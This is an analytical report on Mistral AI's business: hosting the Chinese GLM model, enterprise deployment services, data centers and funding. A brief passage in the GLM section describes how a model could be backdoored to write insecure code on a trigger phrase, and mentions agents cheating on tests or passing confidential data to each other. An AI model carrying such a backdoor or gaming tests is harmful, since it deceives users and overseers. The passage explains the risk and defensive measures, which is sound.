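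Mensch wanted the margin from computing to pay for Mistral's own research, but hosting someone else's free model earns a margin with no research cost. If most of the tokens on the platform came from Chinese models such as GLM, investors could reasonably ask why Mistral was still training its own. Mistral has not published how its traffic divides between models, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to that point.

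### A Chinese model on a European cloud

Mistral presents itself as a supplier of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or company can control without depending on a foreign supplier. Starting its third-party catalogue with a Chinese model seems inconsistent with that position. The United States had put the model's developer, Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Le Recul points out that four days after Mistral's announcement, the US government said it would ask its partners to choose a side. That could become awkward for Mistral, which buys nearly all its processors from Nvidia.

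Le Recul nevertheless considers the decision rational and probably right commercially. It also argues that Mistral's products already contained Chinese technology. Researchers compared configuration files and found that Mistral Large 3 uses the architecture of DeepSeek V3, with the same number of layers and half as many experts, each twice the size. Mistral used its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and this suggests that it trained the model from scratch. Building on a published design is normal in open research, but it makes the line between a European and a Chinese model less clear than the marketing implies.

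Hosting the model locally deals with the two most obvious worries, because the customer's data goes to Mistral rather than Z.ai, and Z.ai can't switch off a copy that Mistral has already downloaded. aivancity argues that the US limits on Anthropic's models in June made downloadable models such as GLM-5.2 an attractive strategic alternative, since a developer that keeps its model only on its own servers can be made to cut customers off overnight.

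Hosting GLM locally doesn't change how Z.ai trained it. Chinese developers have to follow state rules on political content, and the resulting limits may remain in a model wherever it runs. A programmer fixing a payment system will probably never notice them, but they might matter to a ministry that used GLM to answer the public's questions about Taiwan.

Hidden behavior is harder to check. A developer could in principle train a model to work normally until a particular phrase appears, and then to write code with a security flaw. Nobody can reliably find such a rule by reading the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, although Mistral says open weights give customers "the ability to see inside a model". The risk applies to any model whose training the user can't inspect, including American ones, and GLM-5.2 is not known to have this fault. It matters more for agents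 because they act on what they produce.

Customers can reduce the risk by reviewing the code and limiting what an agent can access. Z.ai also limits access in its own tests, letting the agent visit only a few essential websites to stop it from cheating, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card.

Mistral and its customers also depend on Z.ai for the next version. They can keep using GLM-5.2 indefinitely, but Z.ai decides whether, when and under what licence to publish its successors. Z.ai had already changed the licence once within a few months of Mistral's announcement.

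## How did Mistral help enterprises put AI into use?

A large company may get little useful work out of even a good model until someone connects it to the company's customer records, sets which employees may see them and defines what counts as a correct answer. Mistral sends engineers and scientists to customers to do this. It also sells two software products that support the work. Companies use Studio to build and run AI applications, and Forge to train custom models.

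Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, thinks this work holds companies back more than model quality does. He called it "a lot of plumbing" in the February interview with The MAD Podcast, which Chiang transcribed in *Why Enterprise AI Deployment Gets Stuck*.

### How a project runs

One of Lacroix's examples was the shipping group CMA CGM. When a container reaches a port, a worker has to check data in several systems before releasing it. Some containers are so valuable that the company can't risk a mistake. Mistral built an application that does most of the checking.

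Mistral AI, in *Partnering with ambitious enterprises at the frontier*, sets out its general method. Together with Lacroix's account, it suggests that a project goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a use. Mistral and the customer look for a task where AI would bring a measurable benefit, agree how to measure it, and check that the data is ready. At CMA CGM the task was releasing containers.
2. Connect the data. Mistral usually installs Studio where the customer already keeps its data, so that nobody has to move sensitive files. Engineers then link it to the customer's systems and work out what each AI agent may see.
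3. Adapt the model, if a standard one isn't good enough. This can mean a little fine-tuning or much longer training on the customer's documents or code.
4. Install the application. It can run through Mistral's shared API, on capacity reserved for the customer on Mistral Compute, in the customer's account with another cloud company, or on the customer's own machines.
5. Run it and improve it. When a better model comes out, the customer should be able to put the same inputs through the old and new versions and check that nothing has got worse before switching.

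At CMA CGM, the application gathers the evidence, but port workers still decide whether to release the container. Lacroix thinks companies should ask how far they can trust their agents before asking how autonomous to make them. One of his worries is that an agent with access to confidential data could pass it to another agent that publishes it. Each agent might be working correctly, so testing them separately might not catch the problem.

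### What the engineers do, and what they cost

On a Mistral team, deployment strategists manage the project, applied AI engineers build the application, applied AI scientists handle the harder modelling, and deployment engineers keep the system running and secure. They work inside the customer's organization, and the industry calls such staff "forward-deployed engineers".

According to Mistral AI's job advert *AI Deployment Strategist, AI4Engineering*, a strategist travels about 30–60% of the time, runs workshops for the customer's engineers, and works with the customer's security staff to install models, sometimes on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection. The strategist also looks for more work to sell to the same customer. Mistral's own engineers are involved in selling too. They work with clients from before the sale until the system is in place, according to the advert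 *Applied AI, Forward Deployed Machine Learning Engineer*.

Mistral also offers a larger arrangement called an Embedded AI Lab. According to Mistral AI's listing on Amazon's marketplace, a dedicated team works through a list of projects agreed with the customer and trains the customer's staff to take over. Mistral says it has set up more than ten such labs with customers (Mistral AI's *Custom model training*). The listing has no price, and buyers have to request a private quote.

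Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, said in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* that Forge customers who train on their own GPUs pay a licence fee but are not charged for computing. They can pay extra for help with preparing data and for scientists who work alongside their team. Salamanca did not give prices.

### Studio and the purchase of Koyeb

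Mistral introduced Studio in October 2025. An agent in Studio has a goal, inputs and a set of tools. Lacroix said customers should ideally build simple agents themselves, and that Mistral's engineers were more useful for workflows, in which several agents work together on a longer process. According to Mistral AI's news feed, Workflows reached public preview in April 2026. Mistral later added connectors to company data, a toolkit for building search systems, and a record of who changed which prompt.

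When Lacroix gave the interview, Mistral was still developing what it calls a context engine, a feature he wanted in Studio. An agent might need five requests and three table joins to find a figure in a company's databases, and the next agent to need that figure would have to start over. The context engine would save those steps so that other agents could reuse them. That would reduce the customer's computing bill, and probably also the time engineers spend on each new project.

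On 17 February 2026 Mistral announced that it was buying Koyeb, a Paris cloud company. It was Mistral's first acquisition and brought in 13 people, including Koyeb's three co-founders (Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb*). The companies didn't disclose the price. Koyeb had raised $7 million in 2023 from investors including Samsung Next, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026). Samsung Next belongs to Samsung, which led Mistral's €3 billion round in September 2026.

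Koyeb's platform is serverless, meaning developers supply an application and the platform finds machines to run it. It adds machines when traffic rises and can release all of them when traffic stops, so a company whose agents work only in office hours doesn't have to pay for GPUs overnight. Koyeb also provides sandboxes, isolated spaces where an agent can run code it has written without affecting the rest of the system.

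Koyeb (2026) said its whole team would work on Mistral Compute and that its platform would become a core part of it. By late May, Mistral had built Koyeb's technology into Studio, both for customers using Mistral's machines and for those using their own, VentureBeat (2026) reported from Mistral's AI Now Summit in Paris. Mistral had rented out GPUs before this, but a company that just wants to run an application has little use for a bare GPU cluster. Koyeb supplied much of the software needed to run applications on one.

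### Forge

Mistral launched Forge in March 2026 for customers whose problems need more than ordinary fine-tuning. Salamanca said that Mistral's earlier fine-tuning service could get customers to a proof of concept but often not to the performance they wanted. Forge contains the training methods Mistral uses for its own models.

Mistral AI's *Build AI models that know your enterprise* divides the process into six stages. The customer first prepares its data, and can generate artificial examples of rare but important situations. It then trains a model on this material and adjusts the model's behavior, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks the model tries. Next, the customer tests the model against its own business measures, keeps a record of every version so it can return to an earlier one, and puts the model into service.

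Salamanca described a hedge fund that used a private programming language for its trading research. No public model could have learned the language because the fund had never published it. Mistral helped the fund write a set of tests and then trained a model to do better on them. The model was probably a more useful coding assistant, but better results on tests it was trained to pass are weak evidence of a "competitive edge" in trading.

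The telecoms company Ericsson had a similar problem with old code written in an internal language. Engineers each needed six months to learn the system before they could help move the code to a modern one. Salamanca said Forge made the work faster and easier to scale, but didn't say by how much.

Few companies have a problem like this and also the data and staff to train a model. VentureBeat noted that Forge makes training easier but leaves it expensive and technically demanding. At launch Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, though Mistral planned to support others. Customers own the changes Mistral makes to a model for them. But Mistral replaces its base models quickly, so a customer that wants to benefit from a new one presumably has to pay to redo at least some of the training, which brings Mistral repeat business.

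### Emmi AI and industrial engineering

In May 2026 Mistral agreed to buy Emmi AI, a company from Linz, Austria, founded in late 2024. Techzine's *Mistral AI acquires industrial AI specialist* reported that the terms were undisclosed. More than 30 researchers and engineers were to join Mistral's science and applied AI teams, according to Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026).

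Emmi makes AI models that predict physical behavior. An engineer who wants to know how air flows over a new wing normally uses a solver, a program that works through the equations of physics. This can take hours or weeks for each version. Emmi trains a model on the results of many solver runs, and the model can then estimate the result for a new shape in seconds on a single GPU. The engineer can try thousands of shapes this way and run the solver only on the best few. A model trained on past designs may be wrong about a very different one, and Mistral says the solver is still necessary for verification and unusual cases.

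At the summit a few days later, Mistral launched a product for industrial engineering that combines these models with its language models. It named Airbus, BMW and ASML as partners or early users. BMW wanted to use AI in crash simulation. The purchase let Mistral's engineers sell manufacturers a capability that most competitors' language models lack, though it was too early for results.

### Reported results

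BNP Paribas, a Mistral customer since 2023, uses AI agents for "know your customer" (KYC) checks, in which banks verify who their customers are. Banks lose a lot of time on these checks chasing missing documents. In a video shown at the summit, a BNP Paribas representative said the agents had cut the share of incomplete files from 80% to 10% and processing time from weeks to days. The agents run on the bank's own machines, which are in Belgium according to *Mistral AI Now Summit*, van Gilst's notes from attending the event.

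The representative didn't say how many files the figures covered, or whether the bank had changed its forms or procedures at the same time. In a press release from the same week, BNP Paribas (2026) announced that it had renewed its partnership with Mistral for three years. The release described the KYC work but did not give the 80% and 10% figures. The bank said experts still check all risks and decisions.

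BNP Paribas had also rolled out an AI platform to 65,000 users in its corporate and institutional banking division. That number may include people who rarely open the platform, and some of the use may not involve Mistral, because the bank uses models from several suppliers.

ASML uses Mistral's models to find faults in its lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The machines run day and night in customers' factories, so every hour of downtime is expensive. ASML has given at least three figures:

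- In a video at the summit, a representative said a new system was 120 times faster than the existing method, with similar accuracy.
- Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, said that diagnosing one kind of failure could fall from more than ten hours to eight minutes, as MarketBeat reported. That is at least 75 times faster.
- ASML (2026) wrote in June that early pilots had identified certain errors "more than 70% faster", again matching engineers' accuracy.

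These figures could all be true of different faults. If the last one means the time fell by 70%, a ten-hour diagnosis would still take three hours. At 75 times faster it would take eight minutes, and at 120 times, five. The difference between 75 and 120 hardly matters to a chip factory. Whether the typical fault takes minutes or hours to diagnose matters much more, and ASML hasn't said. A technician still has to repair the machine after finding the fault.

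Mistral's government customers include HTX, the agency that develops technology for Singapore's police and other home affairs services. Mistral says it helped HTX adapt existing models and build HTX's own series, called Phoenix. HTX trained Phoenix on material relevant to those services and on ten languages spoken in Singapore, including Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Mistral expects officers to get more accurate answers from Phoenix than from other models but gives no measurements.

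All of these results are testimonials from Mistral or its customers, and none has a published method. The two customers with the best numbers also have a financial interest in Mistral's success, because ASML is its largest shareholder and BNP Paribas was one of the banks behind the March loan. The figures are good evidence that large companies used Mistral's models for real work, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained.

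### Accenture and Capgemini

Mistral had about 1,000 employees in May 2026, too few to install AI in every large company that might want it, so it also works through consultancies. In February 2026 it signed a multi-year agreement with Accenture, which has about 784,000 staff. Mistral supplies the models and software, while Accenture designs each system, installs it and extends it across the client's organization (Consultancy.eu's *Accenture and Mistral AI join forces for sovereign AI in Europe* (2026)). The two companies also planned joint products and training courses, and Accenture became a Mistral customer.

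The French consultancy Capgemini has a similar role. It offers staff around the world and knowledge of clients' industries, particularly for regulated clients that want AI on their own premises (Capgemini's *Redefining what’s possible with generative AI*). It has also used Mistral's models to build a private assistant for its own software engineers (Mistral AI's *Bringing customers to the frontier*).

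Mistral presumably gives up most of the installation fees when a partner does the work, but it can still sell the software and computing. It also has less control over what the client buys. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reports that Accenture expected to more than double its business with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, so its consultants have many other products to recommend.

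### Is Mistral becoming a consultancy?

VentureBeat compared Forge's use of embedded scientists to the early strategy of Palantir, the American data company that sent engineers to help clients use its software. The risk is that customers will always need this help. A software company can sell another copy of its program at almost no cost, but if every new customer needs a Mistral team for months, revenue can grow only as fast as Mistral hires, and salaries take up much of the income.

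Mistral had much higher revenue per employee than the consultancy Accenture in early 2026. Accenture took in $18 billion in the quarter to February, or about $92,000 per employee when annualised. Techzine put Mistral's annual run rate at $400 million that month, which is about $400,000 for each of the 1,000 people it had in May. But Mistral's total includes licences and tokens as well as services, so the services alone could still be earning very little.

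Mistral's best reply is that corporate AI projects fail at deployment, so a company that sells only models will lose customers who can't use them. Mistral AI's *AI transformation. In your hands* claims that 95% of AI initiatives stall or fail to deliver value, but it gives no source, and Mistral sells services meant to fix the problem. Lacroix's account of missing connections, unusable data and confused permissions is more convincing because it explains why a good model might not help.

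Lacroix also expects the work to get easier. The connections Mistral builds for a customer's first project can serve the next one, and Mistral's engineers learn which features Studio needs. If this works, the tenth project for a bank should take far fewer people than the first. In February most customers were still at the building stage, and Lacroix guessed that their own employees might be able to do much of the building in about another year.

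The services could also help fill Mistral's data centers, since agents use many tokens. Once Mistral's engineers have set up a customer's agents, the customer will need more computing every month but not many more engineers.

Mistral earns computing revenue from agents only if they run on Mistral's machines. BNP Paribas, its showcase customer, runs its KYC agents on its own machines, and under the new three-year agreement the bank promised only to "explore" Mistral Compute. A Forge customer that trains models on its own GPUs also pays Mistral nothing for computing. But ASML and Capgemini, which both work closely with Mistral, agreed to buy future capacity, so the services may sometimes bring in computing customers.

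## Which data centers did Mistral have, and which were still to come?

By late 2026 Mistral had one large data center that was certainly working, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 km south of Paris. It had announced a smaller one at Les Ulis, in the same area, and another at Borlänge in Sweden. It also held shares in a company that plans a far larger campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris.

| | Bruyères-le-Châtel | Les Ulis | Borlänge |
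|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 to 44 MW | 10 MW | 23 MW at first |
| GPUs | Nvidia GB200 and 13,800 GB300 | Unclear | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Purpose | Training, some inference | Inference | Probably both |
| Building | Eclairion | Apparently Digital Realty | EcoDataCenter |
| Promised opening | 2025, then second quarter of 2026 for the GB300s | Third quarter of 2026 | 2027 |
| Latest known state | GB200s in production since February 2026; Nvidia described the 44 MW site as unfinished in June | Announced in May 2026; no clear confirmation that it opened | In preparation |

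### What Mistral owns and what it rents

Mistral doesn't seem to own any of the three buildings. The French company Eclairion owns and runs the data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and Mistral installs its own hardware there, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). In this arrangement, called colocation, the landlord provides the space, electricity and cooling.

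When Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, spoke in May of "owning the hardware layer", he presumably meant the processors and the equipment around them. Owning these lets Mistral decide which GPUs to buy, how to connect them and whose work they run. Mistral could also start without first finding land, getting a grid connection and putting up a building, because Eclairion had already done that with €160 million from the investment firm Tikehau Capital, as the trade publication DCD reported.

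The drawback of renting is that Eclairion's capacity limits how much Mistral can grow at the site. According to DCD, the site has a maximum capacity of 60 MW, in separate modular units. If Mistral uses 44 MW, it could add at most 16 MW there unless Eclairion expands, and less if other tenants use some of that capacity.

### When Bruyères-le-Châtel started work

Published opening dates for this site range from 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. In March 2025 the companies building it promised to deliver 18,000 GPUs that year, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025). In September 2025 BeBeez still expected them to be online by the end of the year. Heise's *European AI Autonomy*, citing Reuters, later reported that Mistral's first data center was due to open in the second quarter of 2026. But in May 2026 Lacroix said the site had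 been training models since early that year.

Most of the confusion about when the site started work arises because its GPUs came in two batches. Mistral AI received the first GB200 racks in July 2025 and put them into production in February 2026, somewhat late. The newer GB300s began to arrive in December 2025. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks on Mistral's March loan, dates the installation of 13,800 GB300s to the second quarter of 2026.

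It's less clear whether Mistral met that later date. In June Nvidia wrote that the GB200s were operational but that Mistral "is building" the 44 MW data center. Mistral doesn't appear to have said since then that all the GB300s are running. So 44 MW is probably the capacity Mistral had equipped the site for, or was about to, and some of it may not have been in use by September.

The GPU counts are also hard to reconcile with 44 MW. Nvidia says 18,000 GB200s were running in June. If Mistral then added 13,800 GB300s, it would have 31,800 GPUs, which would need about 64 MW by Mensch's rule of thumb of two kilowatts each. That is more than Eclairion's whole site can supply. The original plan of 18,000 GPUs in 40 MW works out at 2.2 kilowatts each, so the rule of thumb doesn't explain the mismatch.

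Laurent noted in March that Mistral had not said how much of the 44 MW the GB300s would use. By the same rule they would need about 28 MW, which leaves enough power for roughly 8,000 GB200s. Mistral may have put the rest of the GB200s in another building. BeBeez reported that Scaleway, a French cloud company, was helping to bring them online, so it might host some. Or Nvidia may have repeated the number from the 2025 announcement without counting what Mistral had installed. Either way, it would be unsafe to add the two batches and credit the site with more than 30,000 GPUs.

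### What happened to Fluidstack

The original plan, in March 2025, was for Fluidstack, a cloud company then based in London, to build the cluster in Eclairion's data center for Mistral to use, in phases and under a multi-year partnership. Six months later, BeBeez named Eclairion and Scaleway as Mistral's partners and no longer mentioned Fluidstack in that role.

In March 2026 Laurent, citing Bloomberg, reported that Fluidstack had cut back its French plans to focus on the United States. The Bloomberg report was about a roughly $10 billion data center at Bosquel in northern France, not Mistral's cluster, and does not establish when or why Fluidstack stopped working on the cluster. Mistral named no industrial partners when it announced the loan that month.

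The change may have had more to do with Mistral than with Fluidstack. Mistral approved its own cloud project in April 2025, a month after the Fluidstack announcement, and started buying equipment. It wanted to look after its training machines itself, so it would have needed Fluidstack less, but it still needed Eclairion's building and power.

### Les Ulis

Mistral announced the Les Ulis data center at its Paris summit in late May 2026. VentureBeat described it as a 10 MW site for inference, due to open in the third quarter. A few days later, the American data center company Digital Realty announced that it would host a 10 MW cluster for Mistral at its Paris South campus (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*).

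These are almost certainly the same site, because the size, area and timing all match. This is an inference, though, since VentureBeat doesn't name Digital Realty, and *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty* (Režić, 2026) describes the Digital Realty deal without mentioning Les Ulis.

At two kilowatts per GPU, 10 MW would power about 5,000 GPUs. That would be small for training a leading model, but inference depends less on size and benefits more from being close to customers. Režić reports that Digital Realty's platform connects thousands of companies, digital service providers and technology partners, which should make it easier to link Mistral's service to their systems and return answers quickly.

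By the end of the third quarter, on 30 September, Mistral was selling regional inference from several European data centers. It didn't list them, so the service doesn't prove that Les Ulis had opened.

### Borlänge

In February 2026 Mistral announced a site in Borlänge, Sweden, with EcoDataCenter, a Swedish data center company. Heise reported that it would open in 2027 with an initial capacity of 23 MW. At the May summit Lacroix said development there would continue through 2027 and that the site would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell.

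Heise also mentions a target of 200 MW by the end of 2027, which it thought probably covered all of Mistral's sites, not just the Swedish one. Nvidia later confirmed this, describing 200 MW "across Europe".

The site could grow beyond 23 MW, since Heise and Mistral's other statements describe it as the first stage of a larger expansion. Its eventual size depends on how much power EcoDataCenter can offer, and Mistral has not given a final figure.

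### The 1.4 GW campus at Fouju

In May 2025 Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX launched a joint venture to build what they called Europe's largest AI campus (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). The venture, called Campus AI, chose a site in Fouju, a village of 650 people. It expects the campus to reach 1.4 GW eventually, more than thirty times the capacity of Bruyères-le-Châtel.

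None of this capacity is Mistral's yet, and most of it may never be. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), the official report on the public consultation, describes about a dozen data center buildings on 70 hectares. Campus AI would rent or sell space in the second phase to cloud and AI companies from France, the rest of Europe or elsewhere. Mistral owns part of Campus AI and could also rent space from it.

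The size of Mistral's stake doesn't appear to be public. RTE (2026), which runs France's high-voltage grid, names the four shareholders but doesn't give their percentages. Some participants in the consultation objected that foreign shareholders held the majority. If they were right, Mistral and Bpifrance together own less than half.

In June 2026 the partners announced that they wanted to expand Campus AI to 3 GW across several French sites. According to Gulf Today (2026), this would give Mistral access to computing capacity "at scale across sites". The announcement didn't specify how many megawatts Mistral would get, when, or at what price.

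At Fouju, Campus AI would first build three data centers, starting work in September 2026 and opening them in early 2028. Nine more would follow from 2029. Durand and Gillard describe a temporary substation of 700 MW by 2028, but the contract RTE signed a month after their report provides only 240 MW by the end of 2027, rising to 700 MW before the end of 2029. The first data centers may therefore open on time but lack their full power for almost two years.

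In 2026, Campus AI hired the French construction group Eiffage to build a substation and shared infrastructure, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site*. The project also met opposition. The regional environment authority called its scale "extraordinary", as Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reported. By October opponents had filed five legal challenges, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir, le paradoxe énergétique du projet Mistral* (2026), a column that mocks them for it. The column calls the campus Mistral's data center, although Mistral shares the project with three much richer partners.

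### How far away the targets are

Mistral aims to have 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW in the European Union by 2030. Those targets are about 4.5 times and 23 times the 44 MW it is starting from.

The three sites Mistral has announced would total 77 MW if they all open at the sizes given, which is 123 MW short of the first target. Filling the rest of Eclairion's site would add at most 16 MW. A larger Swedish site could also help, but it would have to be several times bigger than the first stage to close the gap alone.

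The first buildings at Fouju, which looks like an obvious place to find the rest, aren't due to open until early 2028, just after Mistral's deadline. RTE has promised the campus 240 MW by the end of 2027, but that also has to run the cooling and everything else on the site, whereas Laurent's 44 MW for Bruyères-le-Châtel covers only the computing equipment. Mistral would also be sharing the space with other tenants.

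Mistral may well have other sites it hasn't announced. Bruyères-le-Châtel took about a year to go from public announcement to production, even though the data center already existed. At that speed, Mistral would have to settle on sites for most of the missing 123 MW by the end of 2026 to have them running by the end of 2027. It might also count power it has under contract but isn't using yet toward the target, which would make the target easier to reach but less meaningful.

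The 2030 target is harder to judge because it's further away and Mistral has said less about how to reach it. Going from 200 MW to 1 GW by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 270 MW a year, or six sites the size of Bruyères-le-Châtel. If "by 2030" means the beginning of that year, it would be 400 MW a year. Mistral would probably need a few very large sites, because it can't add that much by renting spare rooms in existing data centers. Campus AI is the only site of that size it has a published connection with, but it isn't clear whether Mistral's 1 GW includes any capacity there. Stanciuc pointed out that Mistral was already selling this capacity in August, before building it.

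### What could slow it down

The most obvious constraint is getting enough electricity to the site. France generates plenty, mostly from nuclear plants, but a data center also needs a line and a substation that can deliver hundreds of megawatts to a single site. RTE created a "fast track" for a limited number of suitable sites, and Campus AI was the first project to use it. Even on the fast track, RTE needs almost two years from signing the contract to deliver the first 240 MW. Campus AI considered 55 sites and chose Fouju partly because high-voltage lines already ran nearby.

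Mistral argued in the summer that France should reserve its cheap nuclear electricity for European companies instead of selling it to American technology groups, according to Stan's *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (2026). This would help Mistral by giving it some protection from competitors for the power. But the argument is a little at odds with Mistral's agreement the same month to let Microsoft use part of its European GPU capacity, described in La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

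The next problem is chips, which take time to put into service even after they are delivered. Mistral needed seven months to get from its first GB200 racks to production. At the summit, Lacroix described his team repairing compute trays, the drawers that hold the processors, and the optical fibers that connect them. Mistral should be faster with later batches because its staff now have experience. But Borlänge will use a new generation of hardware, so they may have to relearn some of the work, and any delay at Nvidia would also delay the site. Nvidia says Foxconn and the French computer maker Bull plan to produce Vera Rubin racks in the Czech Republic and France, which might shorten the final stage of delivery.

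Modern GPUs also produce too much heat for many older data centers. Nvidia puts 72 GPUs in one GB300 rack, so by Mensch's rule a rack draws about 144 kilowatts, as much as a hundred electric heaters. Fans can't easily remove that much heat from such a small space, so the operator has to pipe liquid to the processors and cool it elsewhere. This limits the buildings Mistral can rent and helps explain why it chose Eclairion, which specializes in dense equipment.

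The first phase at Fouju would use dry cooling, which cools the liquid with outside air and uses no water. This avoids a dispute over water but requires many large fans, and nearby residents told the consultation they worried about noise from the cooling and the backup generators. Campus AI might use recycled waste water in the second phase. Sweden's colder climate makes cooling easier for much of the year.

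Problems unrelated to computing can also delay construction. At Fouju, an environmental survey found a corn bunting, a protected bird. The authorities interrupted a public inquiry into the planning rules, and the developer had to change the project's boundaries before a second inquiry could begin. A legal challenge doesn't usually stop building work in France by itself, but lenders may wait until a court has ruled. Mistral avoided most of these problems at Bruyères-le-Châtel by moving into a site that Eclairion had already developed. This will be harder to repeat as Mistral's sites get bigger, because few empty data centers have 100 MW available.

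## What was the €3 billion for, and how much building could it pay for?

A gigawatt of capacity, Mistral's upper target for 2030, would cost between €20 billion and €52 billion, based on figures from Mistral and its suppliers. The €3 billion it raised in September 2026 would pay for roughly 6% to 15% of that if Mistral spent all of it on data centers. Mistral also wants to spend some of the money on research, and it hasn't published how it will divide it.

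### Who invested

Samsung Electronics led the Series D round, in which Mistral sold new shares. PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) reports that the European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that Europe's largest technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. The investment firm EQT manages the fund.

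Advent, funds managed by BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also invested for the first time. Existing shareholders including Nvidia, ASML, Bpifrance and BNP Paribas took part. Microsoft did not take part, although it had agreed in July to spend billions on Mistral's computing capacity.

Mistral hasn't disclosed how much each investor put in. ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion round it led in 2025, but there is no public evidence that Samsung supplied most of the 2026 round. Samsung plans to use Mistral's AI to improve its chip manufacturing, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026).

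The round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Both are post-money valuations, which include the cash raised in the round. Without the new €3 billion, the company was valued at about €18 billion, 54% more than the year before, which is a large rise but less than the near doubling reported in headlines. The new shares make up about 14% of the company.

Mistral had raised roughly $4 billion before its Series D, according to PitchBook figures quoted in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026). The Series D added about $3.5 billion. By comparison, Anthropic raised around $100 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

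### What Mistral said it would do with the money

Mistral and its executives described the purpose in slightly different ways:

- The company's announcement put frontier research first, meaning work on the most capable models. It then listed computing capacity for training, wider infrastructure, commercial growth and expansion abroad.
- Mensch, the chief executive, told CNBC that the money would go toward Mistral's own data centers, capacity it could rent to others, and "bigger and faster models".
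- Mensch told the Financial Times that training and scaling models was "really the purpose of this fundraising".
- Bergqvist, the finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft that the money would power Mistral's models and pay for frontier research.

The profile *Arthur Mensch*, which summarizes the CNBC interview, adds industrial AI to the list. None of the accounts gives an amount for any of these uses.

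Most of the cost of frontier research is computing, so the research and infrastructure purposes conflict less than they seem to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that the leading labs' real advantage is their ability to test new ideas quickly and repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing power. If Mistral buys GPUs and trains a model on them, it can fairly call the purchase either research or infrastructure.

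The division still matters to anyone lending to Mistral, because a GPU that is training a Mistral model can't also earn rent from a customer. Mensch said he gave training priority because customers want assurance that the models will be better a year from now. Arise TV's *Samsung Leads $3.5bn Funding Round For Mistral* reports his argument that Mistral can promise this only if it trains the models itself.

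Mistral may also have stressed research in September because its August announcement had worried people. The French Tech Journal describes a "general freakout" over plans to build capacity mainly for inference. Some observers presumably took those plans as a sign that Mistral was giving up on developing leading models.

Mensch said the round removed a "key bottleneck" in competing with Chinese labs on training, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Raises $3.5 Billion for AI Research in Record EU Funding Round*. He said Mistral would now control an amount of computing "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". He gave no number of GPUs or megawatts, and the total could include rented machines as well as Mistral's own.

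### Would Mistral only double its capacity in five years?

Mensch also told CNBC that Mistral planned in the long term to "fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". As Euronews quoted him, he said in the same sentence that this meant the amount of compute Mistral owns "is going to grow around 100% in the next five years". The Paypers took this to mean that Mistral's own capacity would roughly double.

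Mensch more likely meant that the share of its computing that Mistral owns would grow to around 100%, which also follows from the first half of his sentence, about relying fully on its own capacity. He can hardly have meant that capacity would double, because doubling the 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel would give Mistral 88 MW in 2031, less than half of what it wants by the end of 2027.

Arise TV prints the quotation with an ellipsis between "grow" and "around", so the version without one probably leaves out some words. If the missing word is "to", Mensch was talking about the share. If he said "every year", capacity would double annually and reach 1.4 GW after five years, which is in the range of Mistral's plans. A single doubling is the least likely of these meanings, but the recording would show what he said.

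At €20 million to €52 million per megawatt, another 44 MW would cost between €0.9 billion and €2.3 billion, which Mistral could pay from this round alone. If Mistral wanted to own all the computing capacity it uses, the cost would have no set limit, because it would grow with customers' demand.

In February, Mistral was still a customer of CoreWeave and Scaleway, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). It also relied on hyperscalers outside Europe, so either this will change or "fully" applies mainly to Europe.

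### The $830 million loan

In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million (about €714 million at September's exchange rate) for GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis. Linklaters calls it the first limited-recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe.

With an ordinary company loan, a bank that doesn't get its money back can pursue everything the company owns. With a limited-recourse loan, the bank relies mainly on one project, in this case the GPUs and the income they earn, and can make only certain claims on the parent company. The interest rate, the length of the loan, the collateral and any guarantees from Mistral are not public. In a typical deal of this kind, the risks would fall roughly as follows:

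- Delays and faulty equipment. The parent usually promises to get the project working, so Mistral probably bore most of this risk until the GPUs were running.
- Too few customers, or lower prices. Mistral loses its profit first, and then whatever money it put into the project. The banks lose money only if the remaining income can't cover the repayments.
- GPUs that lose value quickly. The banks can take the machines if the project fails, but they may not get much for them. There was little European experience to help them estimate a resale price.
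- The failure of Mistral itself. The GPUs would still exist, but they would have lost an important user.

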